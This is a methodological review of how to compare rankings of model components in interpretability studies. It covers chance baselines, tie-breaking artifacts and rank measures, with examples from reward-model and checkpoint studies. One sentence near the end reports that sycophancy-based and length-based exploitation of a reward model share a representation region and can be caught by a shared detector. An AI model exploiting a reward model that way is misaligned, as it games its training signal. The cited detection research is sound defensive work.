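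Weighted Jaccard and the share-based measures need non-negative scores. A researcher can keep the signs separate by giving every component two entries, one for a positive score and one for the size of a negative score. Component a then adds no overlap between A and the copy, and weighted Jaccard is 0.38 instead of 1.

It also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after scores are added. Scores of +3 and −3 at two positions in a prompt add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 6. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that this kind of cancellation prevented it from splitting the difference between circuits into a part due to the edges and a part due to the positions. Averaging a signed score over prompts can hide a component in the same way.

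Dividing by the signed total is also risky. In a reward model, the signed contributions to a preference add up to the difference in reward, so each share is a fraction of that difference. But the shares become very large when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In the copy of model A, the signed total is 2.5 and component a's share is −400%.

### Stable order, growing scores

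Comparing the same components by rank order and by score size can lead to different conclusions. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave three language models examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from arbitrary tokens and asked them to complete another. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of the ABA patterns correctly with one example and 99% with ten.

Earlier work identified three groups of heads that perform this task. Abstraction heads convert tokens into variables, induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads convert the result back into a token. Wessel used activation patching to score every head for each role with one, two, four and ten examples, then ranked the heads by signed score, so a head with a strongly negative effect came last.

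In Gemma, RBO at p = 0.9 between neighbouring numbers of examples was 0.81–0.94 for induction and retrieval. The comparison between one example and ten gave lower values, especially in the other models:

| Model | Abstraction | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Wessel compares Gemma's RBO values with a random baseline of 0.12, but that figure is the average number of heads shared by two random top-five lists from Gemma's 208 heads (25/208), not an RBO. The paper's appendix gives about 0.1 for unrelated full rankings, which is also too high. The formula for complete lists gives a chance level of 0.05 for Gemma and 0.01 for the other two models, which have more than a thousand heads each. The correction strengthens Wessel's conclusion that the rankings are related, since even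 Qwen's 0.29 is far above chance.

Gemma's rankings stayed fairly stable, but its scores grew. On ABB patterns, the strongest induction head's score rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten, and the strongest retrieval head's rose from 1.3 to 7.0. Qwen's strongest induction head ended lower than it started, scoring 2.20, 3.51, 2.59 and 1.67 as the number of examples increased.

RBO cannot show this growth, and neither can most magnitude-aware measures. Four induction heads were in Gemma's top five at every number of examples. Their scores, averaged over both patterns, were:

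| Head | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| L14H0 | 1.40 | 9.02 |
| L12H1 | 0.73 | 3.66 |
| L15H0 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| L14H1 | 0.31 | 2.71 |

The cosine between the two columns stays high at 0.97 because rescaling doesn't affect it. Weighted Jaccard on shares is 0.76, reflecting only a modest change in how the total is divided among the heads. On the raw scores it is 0.18, because the total is 5.5 times as large. The raw scores are comparable here because both columns come from the same model and measure the same kind of change in its output. Part of the increase may still come from the output, since patching can cause a larger change when the model favours one answer more strongly.

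Wessel also tested whether the heads already worked when their scores were low. Copying the activations of all three groups from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Copying the induction and retrieval heads' activations into prompts with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%, while copying activations from random heads had no such effect.

In a further experiment, Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over ten-example prompts, summed the averages into one vector and inserted it into prompts with no examples, varying only its size. Multiplying the vector by 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 gave accuracies on ABA of 2%, 22%, 55%, 86%, 84.5% and 21.5%, respectively. All six vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is 1.

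## How much agreement can chance and tied scores produce?

Two lists that share three of their top ten components have a Jaccard@10 of 0.18, however long the lists are. In a reward model with 65 layer contributions, two unrelated rankings would share at least three of their top ten about 18% of the time. Among the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this would happen about once in 13,000 comparisons. Set measures therefore need a chance level, as RBO does.

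### Two random top-k sets

Suppose the first top-k set is fixed and the second is a random choice of k components out of N. Each member of the first set has a probability of k/N of being in the second. The first set has k members, so the two sets share k²/N components on average. The number they share, m, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(m) = C(k, m) · C(N − k, k − m) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The numerator counts the ways to pick m components from inside the first set and the remaining k − m from outside it. At k = 10 this gives:

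| Components | N | Shared on average | Average Jaccard@10 | Probability of sharing three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of a reward model | 65 | 1.54 | 0.087 | 18% |
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.038 | 2.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir's heads | 368 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 0.16% |
| Heads of Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.008% |

Two random sets of unequal sizes s and k, drawn from the same N components, share sk/N components on average. In Lin and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-8B, 13 active heads and a list of 100 would share 1.3 heads by chance, but they actually shared at least 12.4.

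Replacing m with its average in the formula for Jaccard gives k/(2N − k). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses this as the chance level when comparing the 16 most important heads for different samples of a copying task. The formula gives a slightly low value (0.083 instead of 0.087 for 65 layers), but the error is negligible for long lists. The study excludes sink heads, which send most of their attention to an uninformative token, from N. Counting components that could never enter the ranking would make N too large and the chance level too low.

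### Correcting for chance

Research on feature selection, the choice of which input variables a statistical model should use, faced the same problem earlier. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed subtracting the chance level and rescaling:

index = (m − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for unrelated ones. In her example, two runs rank ten features and share two of their top three. Two random top-threes would share 0.9 features on average, so the index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9), or 0.524. For Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial models, which share seven of their top ten heads, the index is 0.69. The same overlap would give 0.65 if each list ranked 65 components and only 0.40 if it ranked 20.

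When k and N are fixed, Kuncheva's index increases linearly with m, so it ranks pairs of lists in the same order as m does. The index is useful when k or N varies. Kuncheva compared ten random orderings at every cut-off and found that the average Jaccard similarity rose steadily with k, while her index stayed near zero.

The index requires sets of equal size. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) extends it to any number of sets of any sizes. The paper sets out five requirements for a measure, including a correction for chance, and shows that none of 15 earlier measures meets them all. Its own measure uses the variance in whether each component is selected. If a fraction f of M sets contains a component, this variance is f(1 − f) · M/(M − 1), which is zero when every set includes the component or every set omits it. The measure is one minus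 the ratio of the average variance over all N components to the average expected from random sets of the same sizes.

For the top fives of models A to E, only a, e and f have nonzero variance. The average variance is 0.07 and the value expected by chance is 0.25, so the measure is 1 − 0.07/0.25, or 0.72. When all sets have the same size, as here, the measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. Nogueira and colleagues derive confidence intervals for it, which apply when the sets are independent samples, such as top-k sets from repeated samples of prompts. They adopt a scale from research on agreement between human raters, on which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor.

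### When important heads cluster in the same layers

These corrections assume that every component is equally likely to reach the top k. Suppose two models with 32 heads in each of 32 layers both have their top ten heads in the same four layers. Even if the choice of heads within those layers were random, the models would share 0.78 heads on average (100/128), eight times the 0.10 expected if the heads were drawn at random from all 1,024. Agreement on which layers matter may be a useful finding, but it is weaker than agreement on which heads matter.

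Very small p-values don't solve this problem. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning and tests their overlap against uniform random sets. The p-values are at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the top ten heads and 3 × 10⁻⁹³ for the top 50 edges. This is strong evidence against the sets being unrelated draws from the whole model, but two versions of the same network were already unlikely to produce unrelated sets.

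A stricter test shuffles the head labels within each layer, which keeps the number of top heads in each layer fixed. The expected overlap is the sum over layers of ab/n, where a and b are the two rankings' counts of top heads in a layer and n is the number of heads in that layer. Pandey applied this test to the heads shared by sycophancy and judging false statements. In eight models, none of 10,000 shuffles produced as much overlap as the real rankings, so clustering by layer cannot explain the result.

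Pandey also reports overlap as a multiple of k²/N, which is harder to interpret because its maximum, N/k, differs between models. The maximum is about 14 for Gemma-2-2B and 71 for Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma therefore has a lower multiple than Llama, 12 compared with 56, although Gemma shares a larger fraction of its top heads, 87% compared with 79%.

Rankings for an unrelated task provide another baseline. When Pandey compared sycophancy with tasks about sentiment or topic, the overlap was still four to seven times k²/N, while for tasks that involve judging correctness it was 12 to 25 times. Some heads apparently respond to many kinds of contrast, and neither uniform sampling nor shuffling within layers accounts for the overlap they produce. The unrelated-task baseline also works for a list of 65 layer contributions, where shuffling within layers changes little because each layer has only one attention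 part and one MLP part.

### How many random sets, and which cut-off?

Experiments that intervene on a top-k set also need more than one random set for comparison. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied models that answer questions about images. They scored heads by how much each attended to the relevant part of an image, using 12 versions of the score, and selected 100 heads at a time. They then redirected the heads' attention towards one part of the image and measured how much the answer changed to match.

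None of the 12 sets had a clearly larger effect than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The effects of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against only one could have led to almost any conclusion. The number of random sets also determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/21 (0.048) with 20 sets and 1/251 (0.004) with 250.

Kadir and Sonntag also measured how high overlap can realistically go. Two halves of the same data gave top-100 sets that shared 96 to 99 heads. The median fell to 84 when the image collection changed, to 55 when the type of question changed, and to 49 when the score used different token positions. Overlap can therefore be judged against a practical ceiling as well as the chance level.

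The p-value also depends on k, which a researcher may have chosen after seeing the results. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tests whether four heads that mattered in ablation experiments also rank highly when 192 heads are ordered by how much they copy text. One of the four is in the top 15 (p = 0.28), three are in the top 30 (p = 0.012) and all four are in the top 31 (p = 0.0006). The planned cut-off of 38 gives p = 0.0013. A permutation test that accounts for choosing the best result across three cut-offs and three kinds of score raises this to 0.013, which is still fairly strong evidence.

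### A study where the baseline changes the conclusion

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) test these choices on tasks whose structure they control. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a typical problem, the model receives proofs of p and q and must prove "p and q". Four of the nine tasks need one rule and five combine several. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random, but the rules stay fixed.

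Sheng and Fu mainly compared an ordinary (dense) model with one whose training kept 75% of the weights at zero. Both have eight layers of 128 heads, and after reinforcement learning both types solve more than 93% of the problems. For each task, they extracted circuits that preserve the model's predictions, then compared the two models' top ten components.

One comparison uses groups of connections. A group contains connections in the same layer that link the same types of component and have the same relation to the circuits for simpler tasks. The other counts how many of a circuit's connections belong to each attention head and ranks the heads by this count. Each figure below is an average over 16 matched pairs of circuits, taken either from problems both models solved or from near misses:

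| Jaccard@10, dense and 75%-sparse models | Solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Connection groups, uniform random baseline | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Connection groups, score-weighted random baseline | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

The uniform baseline gives every group that appeared in any observed top ten an equal chance of selection. The score-weighted baseline is more likely to draw groups with high scores in the model concerned. On solved problems, the observed overlap is significant at the usual 5% level against the uniform baseline (p = 0.04) but not against the score-weighted one (p = 0.32).

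However, the weighted baseline can be too strict. If two models had nearly all their score in the same ten groups, weighted draws would usually select those ten too, and even a perfect overlap would barely exceed the baseline. A result close to the baseline means that the top tens agree no more than the spread of scores would predict, though they may still share many groups. At 25%, 50% and 90% sparsity, the overlap with the dense model exceeded the weighted baseline, most clearly at 50% (0.326 compared with 0.186).

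A size-matched baseline measures the overlap between random sets of the observed size, drawn from each circuit's own candidates. It matters most when there are few candidates. For example, two random sets of ten from the same 12 groups have an average Jaccard of 0.72. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single model, Jaccard was 0.78–0.80. The size-matched baseline for the 75%-sparse model was 0.75–0.77, so most of that agreement would have occurred by chance. For the dense model, the baseline was only about 0.6.

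The order of the groups was clearer evidence of repeatability than their membership. Nearly all the same groups were available to both extractions, so shared membership was weak evidence. The order was also similar, with an RBO at p = 0.9 of 0.86–0.88 between repeated extractions, compared with about 0.4 when the researchers shuffled the rankings.

A comparison of dense and sparse models before reinforcement learning also shows that raw Jaccard values can be misleading. Jaccard was 0.14–0.15 for models with eight layers and about 0.40 for models with four. The size-matched baselines were 0.14–0.17 and 0.38–0.39, so the four-layer models scored higher almost entirely because they had fewer groups.

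### How a tie rule creates agreement

The drop from 0.666 to 0.028 for heads comes instead from how tied heads are ordered. The scores are counts of connections, so many heads have equal scores, and Sheng and Fu's original rule listed tied heads by layer and head number.

Suppose two models each have three heads with high counts, none of them shared, and the other 1,021 heads in each model tie. If ties are broken by head number, the same seven heads fill the remaining places in both top tens. Jaccard is then 7/13, or 0.54, although the scores contain no evidence of agreement. If ties were instead broken independently at random, the top tens would share only about 0.09 heads on average.

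A random baseline does not detect this error. Sheng and Fu's uniform baseline for heads was 0.199 on solved problems, and the observed overlap of 0.666 exceeded it with p < 0.001. The test correctly ruled out random selection, because the tie rule had selected the heads systematically. Sheng and Fu computed the baseline by drawing only from the 31 heads that had appeared in an observed top ten. Drawing from all 1,024 heads would have lowered it to about 0.005 and made the result look even stronger.

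Another warning sign was that models trained from different seeds had head overlaps of 0.56–0.95 on solved problems under the same tie rule. Head numbers are arbitrary in separately initialised networks, so overlaps this high are suspicious.

To check the result without ties, Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and summed the absolute scores for each head. No two heads tied at the cut-off. The average Jaccard between the dense and 75%-sparse models was 0.00585, against 0.00534 for random sets. The models shared one head in total across the nine tasks, when chance would give 0.88. Ranking heads by the measured effect of ablation or activation patching also gave 0.00585. These checks used models from a different training seed than the main comparison, but they agree with its result when ties are broken at random.

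### Handling ties at the cut-off

The same mistake can make a poor recommendation system look excellent. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, studied tests in which a system must rank one relevant product above 30 others. The test data listed the relevant product first, and the sorting routine left tied products in their original order. On 30,000 Amazon examples, a simple score based on shared product attributes placed the relevant product in the top ten almost every time. Breaking ties independently of the original order lowered the rate to 35%, close to the 32% expected if all 31 products tied.

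One way to break ties is to order tied items by a hash, a number computed from the item's identifier and a fixed seed. This works for evaluating one ranking, but using the same hash for two component rankings would put tied components in the same order in both and create the same false agreement as breaking ties by head number. A repeatable order is therefore not enough, because the two rankings need independent random orders for their tied components. *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking* (Lin and Yang, 2018) proposes breaking ties by a permanent identifier because the search engine Lucene can order tied documents differently each time it builds an index. Using that method to compare two lists would create the same false agreement.

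Averaging over random orders of the tied components, as Corsi and Urbano do in their a-variant of RBO, removes both the bias and the noise. At depth k, the numerator of that variant is the expected number of components shared by the two top-k sets. If the tied group is large, moving the cut-off above it is usually better, because including only some of its members would be arbitrary.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the circuit, the extraction method, the pruning threshold, the scoring rule, the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline. They also recommend stating whether a head's queries and keys, which determine its attention pattern, count as one component or two, whether the claim concerns heads or connections, and which control experiments, if any, limit the claim's interpretation.

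Guo and colleagues add two checks that are easy to apply to component rankings. One is to report how many items tie and how often a tie crosses the cut-off. The other is to shuffle the input before sorting and see whether the result changes. When two component rankings are compared, their inputs must be shuffled independently. If the overlap then falls, some of the original overlap came from the order in which the program stored the components.

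## What have comparisons of reward models found?

No published study appears to have used RBO or a Kendall distance to compare the component rankings of two reward models. Researchers have applied these measures to other attribution rankings. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses RBO to compare which parts of a prompt most influence a model before and after fine-tuning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses RBO, Kendall's tau and Spearman correlation to compare methods of scoring training documents.

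Among studies of reward models, Nadaf's comes closest to comparing component rankings between models. It ranks the components of two models by the same method, but measures the overlap between lists only within each model. The models are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork), which produces a single score, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which combines 19 scores. Both have 32 layers and therefore 65 components. Nadaf ran them on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

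### The components that rank highest

For each of 200 pairs, Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of their direct contributions. The table gives the three components that reached the top ten most often and the number of pairs in which each did so. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM | Jaccard@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | MLP 31 (199), MLP 30 (196), MLP 29 (186) | MLP 31 (196), MLP 30 (139), MLP 29 (112) | 1.0 |
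| Safety | MLP 31 (198), MLP 30 (197), MLP 29 (193) | MLP 31 (193), MLP 12 (139), attention 30 (101) | 0.2 |
| Correctness | MLP 31 (199), MLP 30 (195), MLP 28 (193) | MLP 31 (192), MLP 30 (152), attention 30 (110) | 0.5 |

The last MLP layer ranked in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every case. If the rankings were random, each component would rank there for about 31 pairs. Nadaf concludes that, judged by direct contributions, the reward signal in both models comes from the last three MLP layers. That describes Skywork well, but ArmoRM's list for safety includes an attention layer and an MLP layer from much earlier in the network.

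The Jaccard column is not in Nadaf's paper, but it can be calculated from the published lists. Two random top threes from 65 components would share two or more members only 0.4% of the time, so the agreement on helpfulness and correctness is well above chance. Some of this agreement may reflect the bias of direct scores towards late layers. The lists also rank components by how often they reach the top ten, regardless of how large their contributions are once there, so a component that came tenth on every pair would rank above the last MLP layer.

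### Overlap within each model

The published overlaps compare the ten top-ranked components for different qualities within the same model. In Skywork, Jaccard@10 averages 0.88 (range 0.82 to 1.00). In ArmoRM, it averages 0.50 to 0.58, depending on the quality (range 0.43 to 0.67). All of these values are far above the chance level of 0.087. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses much the same components for every quality, while the multi-objective ArmoRM uses different ones.

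The library scores ArmoRM's components along a fixed average of the 19 directions, so the prompt-dependent weights don't affect these rankings. ArmoRM's design may therefore not explain the lower overlap, which must come from differences in what the layers contribute along that direction.

The differences between qualities could also be partly noise. ArmoRM's second and third most frequent components reach the top ten much less consistently than Skywork's, so a new sample of pairs might well change which components fill the lower places. Splitting the helpfulness pairs in half and comparing the two top tens would test this. If the halves also had a Jaccard of about 0.55, the differences between qualities would be no larger than sampling noise.

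*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies five language models that rate text when prompted, and uses Jaccard similarity to compare each model's circuits for different rating tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits from two halves of the data for one task overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks, so the parts shared between tasks did not come from sampling noise. In the larger models, the same components appeared across data splits, but the top connections varied.

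### What Nadaf compared across the two models

Nadaf compared Skywork with ArmoRM using curves rather than component lists. Multiplying the residual stream after each layer by the reward weights gives a running total of the contributions. The difference between the totals for the preferred and rejected responses shows how the preference builds up through the network. The Pearson correlation between the two models' curves was 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness, each measured on one representative pair.

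These correlations are weak evidence that the same layers matter, because running totals that end in the same direction tend to correlate. Suppose one model's preference grows in equal steps over all 32 layers, while another's stays at zero for the first 16 layers and then grows in equal steps over the rest. The two curves correlate at 0.89, higher than any of Nadaf's three values, even though the first 16 layers contribute only in the first model.

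In Nadaf's other measurements, across all the pairs, the preference reached half its final size about 90–93% of the way through Skywork, but 64–78% of the way through ArmoRM, where the point also varied much more from pair to pair. The library can return both models' component lists for the same pair, but it calculates similarity from the curves, which combine each layer's attention and MLP contributions.

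### Changing the scoring method

Nadaf also tested whether direct contributions identify the components that matter most under activation patching. For the first pair in each of three categories, he replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response. He then compared the size of the change in reward with the size of the layer's direct contribution. The Spearman correlations across the 64 layers were:

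| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations are significant at the 5% level, and all three are negative. Each comes from a single pair, so the values could change considerably with more data. The library's documentation (Nadaf) recommends using direct contributions to explore a model and patching to confirm any important claim.

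The choice of correlation also matters. For ArmoRM on correctness, the two methods have a Pearson correlation of 0.42 (p = 0.0005), which alone would suggest moderate agreement, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.125 (p = 0.33). Nadaf attributes the gap to single extreme components, which can dominate a Pearson correlation over 64 values.

The top of the list changes completely when components are ranked by patching effect instead of direct contribution. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest direct contributions come from the last three MLP layers. The largest patching effects come from the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer, at 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. On the correctness pair, attention layers 11, 9 and 14 have the largest patching effects. The late MLP layers with the largest direct contributions have almost no patching effect.

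Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can compensate when a late layer changes, whereas nothing can replace the early layers. But redundancy cannot explain a near-zero effect for the last MLP layer. Only the normalisation and the reward weights come after it, so no other component can compensate for the change. Replacing the layer's output at the final token with its output at the rejected response's final token should change the reward by roughly the layer's direct contribution, which was 5.60 on this pair.

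Another possible explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's final token keeps its original activation, so patching the last MLP layer cannot affect the reward. If the rejected response is longer, the preferred response's final token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response.

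Swapping an early layer's output may disrupt the model's processing of the whole response instead of removing only the preference. This could explain the largest early effects, such as 30.3, which is almost five times the average reward difference on helpfulness pairs (6.4).

Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the patching procedure. Even so, a ranking can depend heavily on the scoring method. On helpfulness, direct contributions give the same top three components in Skywork and ArmoRM, but patching gives three different ones in Skywork.

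### Ranking responses instead of components

Other researchers have compared reward models by the responses they prefer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten reward models, including both of Nadaf's. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Kendall's tau between the rankings was positive for every pair of models but varied widely.

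In a second test, the models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that internet users had also ranked. The average tau between two models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way. The average tau between a model and the human ranking was 0.29. The models often disagreed about first place. Five chose "Unconditional love", while ArmoRM chose "Gödel, Escher, Bach" and another chose "Sports bra".

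Comparing responses avoids the problem of matching components, because a response such as "Unconditional love" is the same item for every model. But it shows only what the models prefer, not which components produce the preference. Nadaf's tests of behaviour suggest that models with similar top components can prefer different things. Skywork gave lower rewards to confident wording and ArmoRM gave higher ones, although he tested only two pairs.

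The base model also influenced the token rankings. The choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for about 27% of the variance in how similarly the ten models ranked tokens. Models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard also ranked tokens similarly. When Christian and colleagues considered the factors together, leaderboard position explained most of the pattern, and the base model had a small additional effect.

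In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later isolated the effect of the base model by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to make much difference. The researchers say finding out how reward models inherit these values will require mechanistic interpretability.

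Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied directions in the activations of five reward models, rather than the models' components. To find a direction for length, for example, they subtracted the average final-layer activation for short correct answers from the average for long ones. Removing this direction reduced length bias both in an older model that favoured long answers and in newer ones that penalised them. The direction shows what information reaches the final layer, but not which components put it there.

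Other work examines one reward model at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Beigi and colleagues found that ways of exploiting a reward model through sycophancy and through length occupy nearly the same region of its representation space. A detector trained on one also worked on the other. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. SAFER selects the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward itself from such features. Each autoencoder learns its own features, so researchers would have to match features across autoencoders before comparing two models' rankings.

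### How to compare the component lists

Comparing Skywork and ArmoRM directly would take fairly little compute, and a researcher could match their 65 components by depth. But Skywork started from Llama 3.1 and ArmoRM from Llama 3, so matching their attention heads by index would be hard to justify.

ArmoRM also needs a better reward direction than the average of its 19 objectives. Its weights on those objectives depend only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so a researcher could combine the 19 directions using the model's own weights for each prompt. The contributions would then add up to the difference in reward between the two responses, apart from the effect of normalisation.

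Each measure then has its own requirements:

| Measure | Data needed from both models | Unrelated lists | Main problem for these models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard@10 | Top ten components | 0.087 | Ignores order within the top ten |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | Full ranking | 0.154 | A shared first component raises it sharply |
| Kendall's tau | Full ranking | 0 | 71% of pairs lie outside the top ten |
| Cosine | Average signed contributions | Depends on the scores | The largest component dominates |
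| Weighted Jaccard | Shares of the total absolute contribution | Depends on the scores | Hides opposite signs |

Average reward differences are 4.5–9.4 in Skywork and 0.02–0.10 in ArmoRM, but none of these measures depends on the reward scale. Averaging raw contributions gives more influence to pairs with large reward differences, whichever measure is used. Dividing each pair's contributions by their total absolute size before averaging would give every pair equal influence.

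The last MLP layer needs separate treatment because it is likely to rank first in both models. If it does and the other 64 components are in unrelated orders, RBO will average 0.38 at p = 0.9 and 0.70 at p = 0.5. This layer can also dominate cosine similarity. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, it supplies 88% of the sum of squares of the three largest contributions. Recomputing both measures without this layer would show whether the models agree on the other components.

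A better pair for comparing attention heads would share a base model. Of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied, three, including Skywork, use Llama 3.1 8B, and two, including ArmoRM, use Llama 3 8B. If the models in either group started from the same weights, a difference between their rankings would be easier to attribute to reward training.

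## What have comparisons of training checkpoints found?

Checkpoints from one training run share component names, so comparing them avoids the matching problem that complicates comparisons between reward models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. They used EAP-IG to score edges on four simple tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

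Individual heads gained and lost abilities during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name in the name-completion task after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head could continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" but lost this ability late in training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

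The model's method for completing names also stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues divided it into three steps and measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads with the expected function. The shares were generally above 50% at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They selected heads by function at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without lowering the share. A measure that compares heads by name would count that replacement as a loss.

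They also compared which components the circuits contained, using the Jaccard similarity between their nodes (heads and MLP layers). The similarity fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint but rose towards the final circuit, and larger models had more stable circuits. Circuit size varied during training and was greater in larger models. This complicates the results because circuit size can affect both the highest possible Jaccard similarity and the similarity expected by chance.

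### Stable nodes and shifting edges

Fine-tuning can change a model's abilities much faster than pretraining does. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic tasks it initially did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, accuracy rose from 18% to about 80%. They extracted a circuit containing the top 5% of edges before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it.

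The change rate is the number of nodes or edges that differ between neighbouring checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit and averaged over the series. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and changes to both became rarer as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes in two other models and under several methods of fine-tuning.

Part of this difference follows from how circuits are built. A node normally belongs to a circuit if at least one of its edges does, so a head with twenty edges in the circuit can lose nineteen and still count as unchanged. Edges would so change more than nodes even if the changes were random. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the edges changed when they altered 10–90% of the examples. Comparing that variation with the change between checkpoints would help show how much of the change comes from training.

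### Base and instruction-tuned models

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning replaces the important components or only changes how strongly they act. In *Rewired or Gated?*, they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict facts the models had learned. One prompt contains the false statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball, followed by a sentence about his sport for the model to complete. Tuning reduced the share of prompts on which the models followed the false statement from 68% to 26% in Llama, from 65% to 22% in Qwen and from 87% to 37% in Gemma.

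The researchers set their thresholds in advance: a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 counted as high and one below 0.3 as low. For two top-ten lists, this means that eight shared members are enough for a high result and four or fewer give a low one. They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. The similarities between the base and tuned rankings were:

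| Heads | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard@10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Jaccard@20 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

These values support the conclusion that tuning kept most of the important heads. The RBO values are far above chance, which is below 0.04 for all three models. Only Qwen's Jaccard@20 is below the threshold for high overlap, with 14 of 20 heads shared.

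However, head overlap did not track the change in behaviour. When the researchers presented the same false facts in a longer, more convincing passage, tuning barely affected the answers. Llama followed the passage 98% of the time before tuning and 95% after. Its Jaccard@10 was 0.67, the same as for the short prompts, where its behaviour had changed a lot. Gemma's overlap was lower for the passages (0.67) than for the short prompts (0.82), although its behaviour on the passages changed by only half a percentage point.

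### Why the edge measures disagree

For edges, the choice of measure determines which model appears to have changed most:

| Edges | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard@10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard@20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jaccard@50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Jaccard@100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Jaccard@1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Tau-b | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

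All three models kept eight of their top ten edges. Qwen changed far more than the others when measured by RBO, but least when measured by tau-b.

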